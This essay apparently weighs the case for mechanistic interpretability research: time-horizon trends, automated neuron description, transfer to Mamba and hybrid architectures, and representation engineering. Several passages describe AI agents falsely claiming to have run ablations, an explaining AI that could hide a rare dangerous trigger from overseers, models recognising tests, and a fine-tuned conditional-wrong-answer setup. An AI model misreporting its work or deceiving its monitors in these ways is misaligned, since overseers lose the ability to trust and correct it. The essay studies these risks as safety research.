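Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that should produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double five times during an 18-month project, so the newest models at the end would have time horizons 32 times as long as those at the start. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, and 32 times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

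The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around 7 months for the period from 2019 to 2025:

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |

The recent growth rate seems fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put the 18-month growth anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the figure of five months of work is much less certain than the 32-fold growth. Both figures assume that the trend continues. METR also warned in January that the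 trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. At that point it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

The calculation is a good reason to distrust any plan to study one model for 18 months and then apply every detail to its successors. It also means a safety method tested only on today's models may have to work on very different ones by the time anyone relies on it.

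But time horizon measures what a model can do, and doesn't directly measure how many parts it has or how tangled they are, so a 32-fold longer horizon does not make a model 32 times harder to understand. For *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Cammarata reports similar results for language models of very different sizes, including some with trillions of parameters. If that is right, a good method could carry over to a much more capable model with little extra work.

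Some of the changes that matter most for safety don't follow the horizon closely either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests far more often than its predecessor, and Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. An interpretability project can become outdated after one such change, or remain useful through five doublings of the horizon.

The doublings also describe some kinds of work better than others. Models did much worse when METR tested them on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This makes it harder to predict when AI will be able to do a whole research job, whether building a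 more powerful model or understanding an existing one.

### What is useful before the work is finished

Nanda accepts most of the argument from short timelines. In the interview with Wiblin, he doubted that anyone would understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level ones. But he thinks unfinished research can still be useful. His view of the field has moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The interview's summary suggests that identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people muddle through, if other methods fill the gaps.

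Those percentages are hopeful guesses, since nobody can count the concepts a model is using. But a partial understanding of a model can still be useful. Researchers didn't need a full account of Claude Opus 4.6 to find the faulty translations that made it answer in Russian. Amodei likewise says the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose.

This reply does little to support ambitious interpretability, because it justifies funding partial tools but not the long programme that critics call too slow.

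Partial tools also have a timing problem, because they have to be ready for each new model. SAEs need a newly trained dictionary, and probes need labelled examples. This is one reason for the renewed interest in neurons, which are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that, in open models, steering behaviour through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and needed no extra training or labels. Researchers still have to work out what the neurons do, but they can start as soon as the model is finished.

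### How much should a hedge cost?

Legg's estimate implies a 35% chance that Minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028. If funders spent everything on methods that could be ready by then, they would gain little from the extra years if AI took longer. This argument for hedging applies to any slow research that could eventually be very valuable.

It also implies a price. Suppose a quick project is certain to be ready in time and has a value of 1. A slow project will deliver at the start of 2028 and is worth V if it arrives before Minimal AGI and nothing if it doesn't. On Legg's numbers, the slow project is the better choice only if

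0.35 × V > 1

so V has to be more than about 2.9. If the slow project also has only a one-in-five chance of working at all, V has to be more than about 14. Full understanding of a large model could well be worth 14 times as much as a better probe. But the project would probably finish long after 2028, so it would need a still higher value to make up for its lower chance of being in time.

The assumption that late results are worth nothing is too harsh. Minimal AGI might not be dangerous immediately, and people will still want to understand AI systems after it arrives. Relaxing the assumption makes slow projects look better. But each team added to a hedge contributes less, because the first few teams on a neglected approach learn more than the fiftieth. The field already had a substantial hedge in 2025, when far more people worked on reverse engineering than on pragmatic projects. The argument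 for hedging supports keeping a good part of the reverse engineering work, especially now that two large laboratories have moved away from it, but not returning to a field in which most people do it.

### Buying time

Amodei wanted governments to use export controls on chips to keep democracies ahead of China in AI. Democracies could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building truly powerful systems. He thought even a one- or two-year lead could decide whether an "AI MRI" essentially worked by the time it was needed, and that without a lead, competition would make slowing down essentially impossible.

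At METR's current rate, holding capabilities still for one year would put off a tenfold increase in time horizons, and two years would put off a hundredfold increase. That would greatly help anyone trying to understand a model before its successors replaced it. But on Amodei's earliest dates, even a two-year delay would not be enough, because it would move AI's arrival from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 or 2029, and the earliest date for the "MRI" is 2030. The plan works only if AI arrives later than Amodei feared or interpretability goes unusually well, and only if the leading country or company agrees to use its lead this way.

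Interest in slowing down has grown since then. Anthropic plans to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a policy proposal on the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. A slowdown would help all safety research, especially the research that takes longest. A donor who finds this reply convincing might do better to fund work on slowdown policy first, because without a slowdown the long-term interpretability programme may not have time to produce useful results.

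### Getting AI to do the work

People can't read millions of neurons or features by hand, and the Chinchilla study took many months to explain one narrow ability. Automated interpretability hands this work to language models. The basic version goes as follows:

1. A program collects passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with some that don't.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
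3. A second model sees only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on new text.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations and scores the description.

Newer systems replace the single description-writing step with an AI agent that runs its own experiments. The agent might write new passages to test a hypothesis about a neuron, or trace which other neurons feed into it.

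A project of this basic kind that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. The newer figures count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The improvement is striking, but it would be wrong to credit all of it to automation, because the two projects used different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata also says the exact figure depends on where one sets the thresholds.

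Tigges and colleagues got the strongest results, using AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. In a harder test than telling activating passages from random text, the team switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that another model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the huge body of text the team searched.

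There are also signs that agents can help with safety problems directly. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent, or a simple similarity search, to choose relevant neurons, which then helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on 10 kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained a model. It improved the scores on all 10 without making the models less capable.

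That last result supports automating safety research, but not necessarily interpretability. Claude could improve the scores because benchmarks measured its success, and it didn't have to explain why the failures happened. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability suits automation because a computer can check much of its progress, as in the prediction tests for neurons. The post adds that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Finding out whether a model would betray us has no such objective, unlike predicting a neuron's activity.

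Automation also has to speed up interpretability by more than it speeds up AI. Let T_I be the time that interpretability needs at its present pace and T_C the time until dangerous AI arrives at its present pace. If automation makes them s_I and s_C times faster, interpretability finishes first only if

s_I / s_C > T_I / T_C

Amodei estimated that interpretability would take 5 to 10 years to mature and that powerful AI could arrive in as little as one to two. On those estimates, interpretability would have to speed up 2.5 to 10 times as much as AI development to be ready in time. That could happen, since describing neurons is repetitive work that many agents can do in parallel. But METR's finding suggests AI development has already sped up a good deal, and nobody has published a comparable figure for interpretability.

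### Can people trust the AI's explanations?

AI agents doing interpretability research sometimes make plain mistakes. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which test a part of a network by removing it, when their code showed they had not. The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be reproduced, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But this system also relies on AI agents, and the speaker acknowledged that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate them.

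Other explanations are plausible but wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can likewise produce convincing explanations of untrained networks with random parameters.

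Producing millions of explanations makes this worse. If an AI wrote 30 million descriptions and every one was wrong, a check that wrongly passed one in a thousand would approve 30,000. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against specific alternative explanations and to report how uncertain it is. Running the same automated process on a random network would be an easy way to start.

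An accurate description can also leave out what matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, whether the name refers to John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or to the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A test of when neurons activate would not necessarily reveal this omission, because it doesn't measure what they add to the output.

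The most serious worry is that the AI doing the explaining might mislead people on purpose. If developers need their most capable model to interpret other models, they may have to rely on the system they are unsure about. Prediction tests offer some protection, because the AI can't change the real activations and a false description will usually predict them badly. But the AI could describe a neuron accurately on almost all text and leave out the one rare phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour, and this omission would hardly change the description's average score.

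Developers could instead have an older, more trusted model do the interpretability work. The blogger tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If that holds, it would be a good answer to the worry about deliberate deception. The similarity is least likely to hold for ideas that only the stronger model has, which may include the ones people most need to know about.

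People can also test explanations without trusting whoever wrote them. An Oxford proposal, *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), takes the example of a family doctor using a medical AI. The explanation should help the doctor notice the AI's errors rather than persuade the doctor that the AI is right. Researchers could plant errors in a model, give some experts the AI's explanations and others only its answers, and count how many errors each group finds.

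Designing good tests of this kind takes the sort of judgement that METR found lacking in current models, but AI already describes neurons faster than people do. For now, people who can design these tests are probably a better investment than people who describe neurons by hand.

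## Do the findings depend on the transformer architecture?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about the insides of language models by studying transformers. The forum post *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* argues that if the first dangerous AI systems work differently, years of research on attention heads may be wasted. The post says superintelligent AI is unlikely to be a simple transformer, because it would be surprising if people had come close to the best architecture so early. Existing methods might fail on a new architecture, with little time left to develop others, and the new architecture would probably be more complex. The post offers this only as a rough guess. According to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expects a new architecture to improve on the transformer as much as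 the transformer improved on its predecessors.

The objection applies much more to some of the field's tools than to others. An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives each earlier word, so it exists only in a model with attention. Probes and SAEs need only activations, which every neural network has. Some methods also use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. Any network trained in the usual way has those too.

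| Product | What it needs | On a model without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Attention heads | No direct equivalent, though researchers can calculate something similar for some models |
| Head-level circuits, such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small | Attention heads | Researchers have to trace the task again through different parts |
| Attribution graphs | Feed-forward layers to imitate and attention weights to hold fixed | The method needs a new design |
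| Patching | Activations that researchers can overwrite | Works, but the parts to overwrite are different |
| Probes and SAEs | Activations | Work after new training |
| Steering | Activations that researchers can change | Works once researchers find new directions |

### How a transformer repeats a name

The induction head is a good test of whether the circuits carry over, because researchers have found it in many transformers and have looked for its equivalent elsewhere. It lets a model continue "A B … A" with "B". Suppose the text is "Ada Lovelace met Ada", and each word is one token. Two attention heads produce the next word, "Lovelace":

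1. At "Lovelace", a previous token head in an early layer attends to the word before and adds a record to the activations there: "the previous word was Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with these records. The record at "Lovelace" matches, so the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the output, which raises its score as the next word.

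The match in the second step becomes a weight through a standard formula. If sⱼ is the matching score for position j, the head gives that position a weight of

e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

If "Lovelace" scores 4 and the other three words score 0, "Lovelace" gets 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95% of the weight. The induction head depends on the first step, because without it nothing at "Lovelace" would match "Ada".

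In a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, these two kinds of head are enough. Barez and colleagues add that induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as the model becomes much better at learning from its prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that in larger models many induction heads form in parallel, and that if researchers remove the strongest, weaker ones can take over with almost no loss of accuracy.

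### The same job without attention

A state space model has no attention heads. It reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, which it updates at every word:

hₜ = F hₜ₋₁ + G uₜ

Here hₜ is the state after word t and uₜ is the model's representation of that word. F controls how much of the old state to keep, and G controls what to add. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, both depend on the current word, so the model can keep some words and drop others. Each Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which blends each word with the few before it.

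Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced how a 130-million-parameter Mamba model does the induction task. In layer 17, the convolution blends "Ada" with "Lovelace" and writes the pair into the state. It does this one word late, at "met", and the team could not explain the delay. When "Ada" appears again, the layer uses it to retrieve "Lovelace" from the state. Tampering with the state in layer 17 reduced the right answer's score more than doing so in any other layer.

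Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) also found this delay in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3. They corrupted the first "C", which made the models fail, and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. In transformers, restoring them at "3" brought back the right answer, as expected from an induction head. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the information about "C" had moved one position further, to "F". Mamba could not learn the task without its short convolution. Without the convolution, it could still learn a harder task with a structure more like that of real sentences, and it then used two layers much as a transformer does.

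So the algorithm carried over to Mamba, but different components implemented it. Someone who knew about induction heads would have known what to look for but would still have had to find it again. This extra work is a smaller drawback than it might seem, because researchers often have to retrace circuits even when they move between transformers. For example, the mechanism for choosing a name in GPT-2 small looked different in GPT-2 medium.

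### Do the other tools carry over?

Three studies from 2024 tested other interpretability methods on models without attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) compared Mamba and RWKV, another model that keeps a fixed-size state, with transformers of similar size. They tried to steer seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or resisting changes to the model, using directions computed from contrasting answers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, and 0.2 for a comparable transformer. Neither model's sycophancy changed much. Steering also worked through the state itself, as when adding a "use French" direction to RWKV's state made it answer an English request for a story about a dog in French.

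Their probing test is closer to a safety problem. They fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly when the prompt mentioned Bob and correctly when it mentioned Alice. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether these could find the right answers to hard questions with Bob. One simple probe, based on the difference between average activations, had an AUC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. Another scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector meant to flag the Bob cases as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba. These tools all worked with few changes, but the team did not test any method for tracing circuits.

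Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, came closer to doing so. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size, on facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. They changed Jordan to Pelé, then patched in activations from the original prompt and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

effect = (p_patched − p_changed) / (p_original − p_changed)

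If the probability of "basketball" is 0.9 originally, 0.1 after the change and 0.5 after patching, the effect is 0.5. In both models, the effect was large in the early and middle layers at the end of the person's name, and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. The editing technique that had made a transformer place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also worked on Mamba, even though Mamba lacks the feed-forward layers the technique was designed for.

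Sharma and colleagues could only partly apply one transformer method to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can block the information that an attention head moves from one chosen word to another. Mamba's state mixes everything together, so the team could block a word's information only from all later words at once. The results still looked similar to those for transformers, but the team could not isolate the role of the final word.

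SAE features give the most direct comparison of what the models represent. Wang's team trained SAEs on Mamba and on a small Pythia model, ran both on a million tokens, and found the Mamba feature that correlated most strongly with each Pythia feature. A correlation of 1 would mean the two features rose and fell together perfectly.

| What the team compared with the first Pythia model's features | Average best correlation |
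|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs trained on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on another Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Features differed only slightly more between the two architectures than between two training runs of the same architecture. But the best matches, with correlations near 1, were mostly simple features for single words, punctuation marks or digits. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and the features that matter most for safety, such as one for deceiving a user, are likely to be complex. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures, which suggests that descriptions of neurons in one won't apply to the other. However, earlier research found that only 1–5% of neurons match even between transformers with different random starts.

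These results are encouraging, but they come from small models that could not reason at length or use tools. Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Both architectures read text from beginning to end, and a model cannot recognise whom the text is about until the end of the name, so the task may push different models towards similar solutions. If that is right, the findings will probably hold for other architectures that read in order, and an architecture that does not read in order would be a stronger test.

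### Hybrids, loops and diffusion

Several recent open models, including Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Nemotron-H, combine attention with recurrent parts, which update a state as Mamba does. Some of these hybrids, such as Nemotron-H, alternate attention layers with recurrent ones, while others, such as Falcon-H1, run the two side by side within each layer. Researchers have begun to work out which functions each part performs.

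Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that take two steps, such as finding a ball that belongs to Alice when Alice is in the office. They copied the activations at the end of one prompt into a second prompt, in which Alice was in the garden and Bob's location, the kitchen, occupied the place in the list where Alice's had been. If the activations already contained the answer, the model should lean towards "office". If they contained a position in the list, it should lean towards "kitchen", and if they contained "Alice", towards "garden". (Most of the actual tests used numbers instead of places.)

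Just before the main attention layer for this task, the activations mostly carried "Alice". When the researchers moved Alice to a different location in Nemotron-H's second prompt, her new location beat six alternatives 86% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The attention layer then turned "Alice" into a location. Attention did 95% of this conversion in Nemotron-H, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between words use it. Understanding attention heads is therefore still useful in this kind of hybrid, which also has fewer heads to examine.

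But it would not be enough, because in four of seven hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also retrieve facts from their own memory. Changing a fact stored in that memory multiplied the odds of the answer matching the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7.

The recurrent layers may matter even more for how a model behaves. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read a text, then kept only attention's record of it or only the recurrent state. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at exact recall with attention's record alone, but none with the state alone. The choice of output language survived 70–80% of the time with the state alone and 1% with attention's record alone, and an assigned persona also depended mainly on the state. When the team combined attention's record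 of one text with the state from another, the answer took its facts from the first text and its language from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3.5 depends more on attention for retrieving information and more on recurrence for predicting ordinary text. An auditor who looked only at attention heads could therefore learn where such a model found a fact but miss what had set its persona.

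Mixture-of-experts models depart less from the standard transformer. They replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones and use only a few for each token, while their attention heads can stay the same. Goodfire's neuron study successfully described neurons in one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. This is a good sign that at least one newer method works on these models.

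Looped models run the same layers repeatedly, which lets them compute for longer without generating more text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that their activations often settle into a repeating cycle, and that the stages within each cycle frequently resemble the stages of an ordinary model. When activations do settle this way, researchers could study one cycle in detail and check whether later cycles repeat it.

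It is harder to know what to expect when a looped model does latent reasoning, meaning reasoning that would otherwise appear in its chain of thought. The intermediate steps are still activations, so probes and patching can reach them, but nobody can read them as text to check the tools' results. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), cited in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), addresses the problem directly. Latent reasoning would also prevent chain-of-thought monitoring, so it could make research on activations more necessary as well as harder.

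Diffusion language models are a good test of Sharma's suggestion because they don't have to write from left to right. They start with a text in which many words are masked and gradually fill them in. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained one version of its SAEs on the masked positions, where the model is still choosing a word, and another on the visible ones. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies circuits in models that were first trained to write from left to right and then converted to diffusion. Converted models are useful for this dispute because researchers can compare the same model before and after the change.

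### How long will the transformer last?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't say exactly what those models share with the ones in these studies. Anthropic's circuit tracing shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku had ordinary attention and feed-forward layers, but that model is now old. Developers of open hybrid models have replaced much of the attention in a transformer, though not all of it.

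The computation and memory that attention needs for long texts are a strong reason to replace some of it. Attention compares each word with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. It also has to store information about every earlier word, whereas a recurrent state stays the same size. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, built BASED, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that generated text about 24 times as fast as a similar transformer.

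The same paper gives a reason to keep some attention. It proves that the state of any recurrent model has to grow in proportion to the amount the model must recall exactly. The basic idea is that a state of s bits can take only 2^s values. To remember N independent yes-or-no facts, a model needs a different state for each of the 2^N possible combinations, so s has to be at least N. The limit shows up in practice. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba predicted ordinary text almost as well as a transformer but scored 13% on extracting information from a set of documents, compared with the transformer's 73%.

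Hardware also favours the transformer. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) points out that Nvidia's A100 chip can do up to 312 trillion operations a second with its matrix-multiplication units, but only 40 trillion without them. Attention makes good use of those units. State space models at first did not, and ran more slowly than transformers despite needing fewer operations. Better software later closed much of this gap. A commenter on the pessimistic forum post had met people at a startup that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip that can run only transformers. A new architecture has to beat transformers that already benefit from all this investment, which is much harder than beating them without it.

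In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. In October 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a 98% chance. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market based on a wager between two AI researchers, put the chance at only 64%. The wager is about a "Transformer-like" model, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a hybrid is one. That ambiguity matters more for interpretability than either percentage, because a hybrid might win the bet for the transformer's side even if much of its computation happens in layers that most circuit research has not studied.

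### What if advanced AI is very different?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts that someone who expects advanced AI to be nothing like current language models should be less enthusiastic about its work, but replies that they should also be less enthusiastic about almost all other experimental research on AI safety. If dangerous AI comes soon, the team expects it to look fairly similar to current models. The team also expects people who are used to studying the newest models to be well placed to adapt if the architecture does change.

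The reply is right that a change of architecture could make other methods obsolete too, but some are less at risk than others. A behavioural test could still work after a change that made every known circuit obsolete. Probes would need retraining but no new theory. A donor who takes the objection seriously therefore has a reason to prefer these methods to a map of one transformer's heads. Even Leo Gao's case for understanding why methods work favours general principles over detailed knowledge of a particular model.

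DeepMind's team agrees that much of the field's work transfers badly and suggests concentrating on ideas that have stayed relevant for years, such as superposition. This is plausible, because the argument for superposition depends on a network having more features than dimensions, not on attention. The SAE results for Mamba are also consistent with this. But the tools based on an idea may fail on a new architecture even if the idea still applies. The pessimistic post warns that more efficient networks might pack their features together far more tightly. Superposition would then matter even more, but SAEs might no longer be able to undo it.

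Funders could ask teams that claim a general finding to test it on a hybrid or a diffusion model as well. This would help show which results hold when the architecture changes, and it would cost little, since most of the experiments on Mamba used small open models.

### Did induction heads help to build their replacements?

Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to two state space models, H3 and BASED. The link is clear for H3. Fu and colleagues found that existing state space models did badly on two simple tasks from research on induction heads. They then designed H3 to supply the two missing abilities, remembering words that follow a particular event and comparing words across the text.

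| Model | Induction task | Recalling pairs | Error on real text (perplexity, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

The improvement on real text was large, but H3 had learned only an easy version of recall. Fu's test used a vocabulary of 10 symbols. When Aryaman Arora and colleagues used 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192, H3 almost never gave the right answer, while a transformer was nearly perfect.

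BASED came from a closer study of this failure. Simran Arora and colleagues combined an approximation of attention that takes less compute, applied to the whole text, with exact attention over the last few dozen words. The resulting model beat Mamba by about 6 points on practical recall tasks but was still well behind a transformer. Interpretability deserves only part of the credit, because researchers had used recall tasks of this kind since at least 2014, long before anyone described an induction head. Arora's team also judged their models by accuracy, without tracing circuits.

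Aryaman Arora's team examined the internals of BASED and found that it solves the recall task with the same two-step induction as a transformer. This may be because engineers reject new architectures that can't do what attention does. If the transformer's successors have to pass the same tests, researchers can reasonably start by guessing that they pass them in the same way.

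## Is it a mistake to start from the smallest parts?

Even if transformers last for decades, researchers may be studying them at the wrong level of detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up what every neuron contributed. Weather and minds are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. The whole has regular patterns that no single part has, so people who study such systems usually start with the patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study AI models the same way.

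They also doubt that a model's decisions break down into steps a person could follow, since people's own decisions often don't. A driver may pick one parking space over the one beside it for an obvious reason, such as shade from a tree. More often, the choice comes from many small influences that the driver never noticed.

The critics' most concrete evidence is that a model often keeps most of its behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. They conclude that the organisation of the parts matters far more than what any one part does.

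That conclusion depends on which behaviours one tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an experiment that removed a small part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on questions that needed two steps of reasoning.

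The comparison with weather also overlooks that researchers can read and change every number in a network, whereas nobody can measure every molecule in the atmosphere. And sciences that start with large patterns sometimes move on to smaller parts. Doctors first recognised sickle-cell disease in 1910 from the shape of a patient's blood cells. In 1949 chemists traced it to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, a protein they would have had no reason to examine if they hadn't known about the disease. Nobody could have designed today's gene therapies for it without that discovery. This history supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for starting with large patterns, but it also shows the value of going on to study the parts.

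### Krueger's car and elephant

David Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, questioned whether safety researchers should start from a finished network. Suppose you need a safe vehicle, and you have a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. You could replace the car's bad parts, or you could study the elephant until you understood it well enough to make it safe and predictable. Krueger compares mechanistic interpretability to studying the elephant, and building AI from parts that people already understand, such as separate modules and explicit rules for reasoning about probabilities, to repairing the car. He associates this second approach with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

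Krueger argues that if people could build an AI that was both understandable and competitive, then intelligence must rest on fairly simple principles. He asks why it would be easier to extract those principles from a neural network than to design a system around them. If there are no such principles, reverse engineering won't produce a safe and competitive system either. He suspects that there are none, and that people could not fully understand a very advanced model even with the right tools.

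In the comments, John Wentworth replied that nobody has a broken car. He compared existing designs to two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises, and said people study the elephant to learn the mechanics they would need to build an engine. LawrenceC added that nobody knew how to build a car that could do what GPT-3 did. Neel Nanda thought that even if researchers could identify all the pieces of a network, they might still be unable to work out for themselves which pieces to build and how to connect them. Krueger answered that both routes are difficult, nobody knows which is harder, and people should probably try some of each.

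Four years later, the leading AI systems are still large neural networks, so somebody has to examine them whether or not they are a good way to build AI. But LawrenceC also conceded that the field had never fully reverse-engineered an algorithm from a large network that people could not have written more easily themselves. Koen Holtman compared the field's task to proving that a tangled program is safe after an amateur has adjusted it until it passes its tests. Software engineers who need proofs gave up on this long ago and now design their programs to be checkable from the start. The sparse transformers that Gao's team trained at OpenAI follow part of this approach, although they are still neural networks that learn from data.

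Ryan Greenblatt thought Krueger's argument applied only to complete reverse engineering. He argued that researchers could get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger replied that they probably do need to know this. Later results favour Greenblatt, at least for partial evidence. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, and they didn't have to work out how it chose its words to do so. Krueger also expected advanced systems to use resources outside themselves, as people use paper to extend their memory, so that understanding the model alone would not be enough. This worry has held up better, since AI agents now keep notes, run programs and search the web.

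### How representation engineering works

Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. To find a model's representation of honesty, for example, researchers could do the following:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "Answer the customer honestly" and "Answer the customer dishonestly".
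2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations at the same layer and position.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first in each pair, and average the differences to get a direction, v.
4. Read the concept in a new activation, a, by calculating the dot product a · v.
5. Strengthen the concept by replacing a with a + cv, or remove it by replacing a with a − (a · v / v · v)v.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first pair of prompts gives activations of (3, 1) for honest and (1, 1) for dishonest, while the second gives (4, 3) and (2, 1). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 2), so their average, v, is (2, 1). The honest activations have an average score of 9 and the dishonest ones an average of 4. A new activation of (1, 3) scores 5, which is closer to the dishonest average. Adding v to it gives (3, 4), which scores 10. Removing the direction of v from (1, 3) gives (−1,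 2), which scores 0.

These steps don't require a circuit, or even a guess about what either neuron does, but they don't guarantee that v represents honesty. The second neuron contributed to v only because of the second pair, and the honest prompt in that pair might just have been more formal. More pairs would help if they varied in tone, but not if the honest prompts were always the formal ones.

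Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they and others have used the method to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects, and to edit their values. Their essay gives no figures. In tests by other teams, the method has been better at reading concepts than at changing behaviour. On AxBench, for example, directions computed from differences in average activations detected concepts best but steered models far worse than simple prompting did. When Anthropic audited Sonnet 4.5, directions from a few pairs of prompts worked as well as SAE features.

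Anthropic's July 2026 paper suggests one reason for the gap between reading and changing. The researchers made a direction for each of many concepts by taking the model's activation when asked to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting its average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each direction into a combination of patterns that make the model more likely to say particular words at some later point, and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance.

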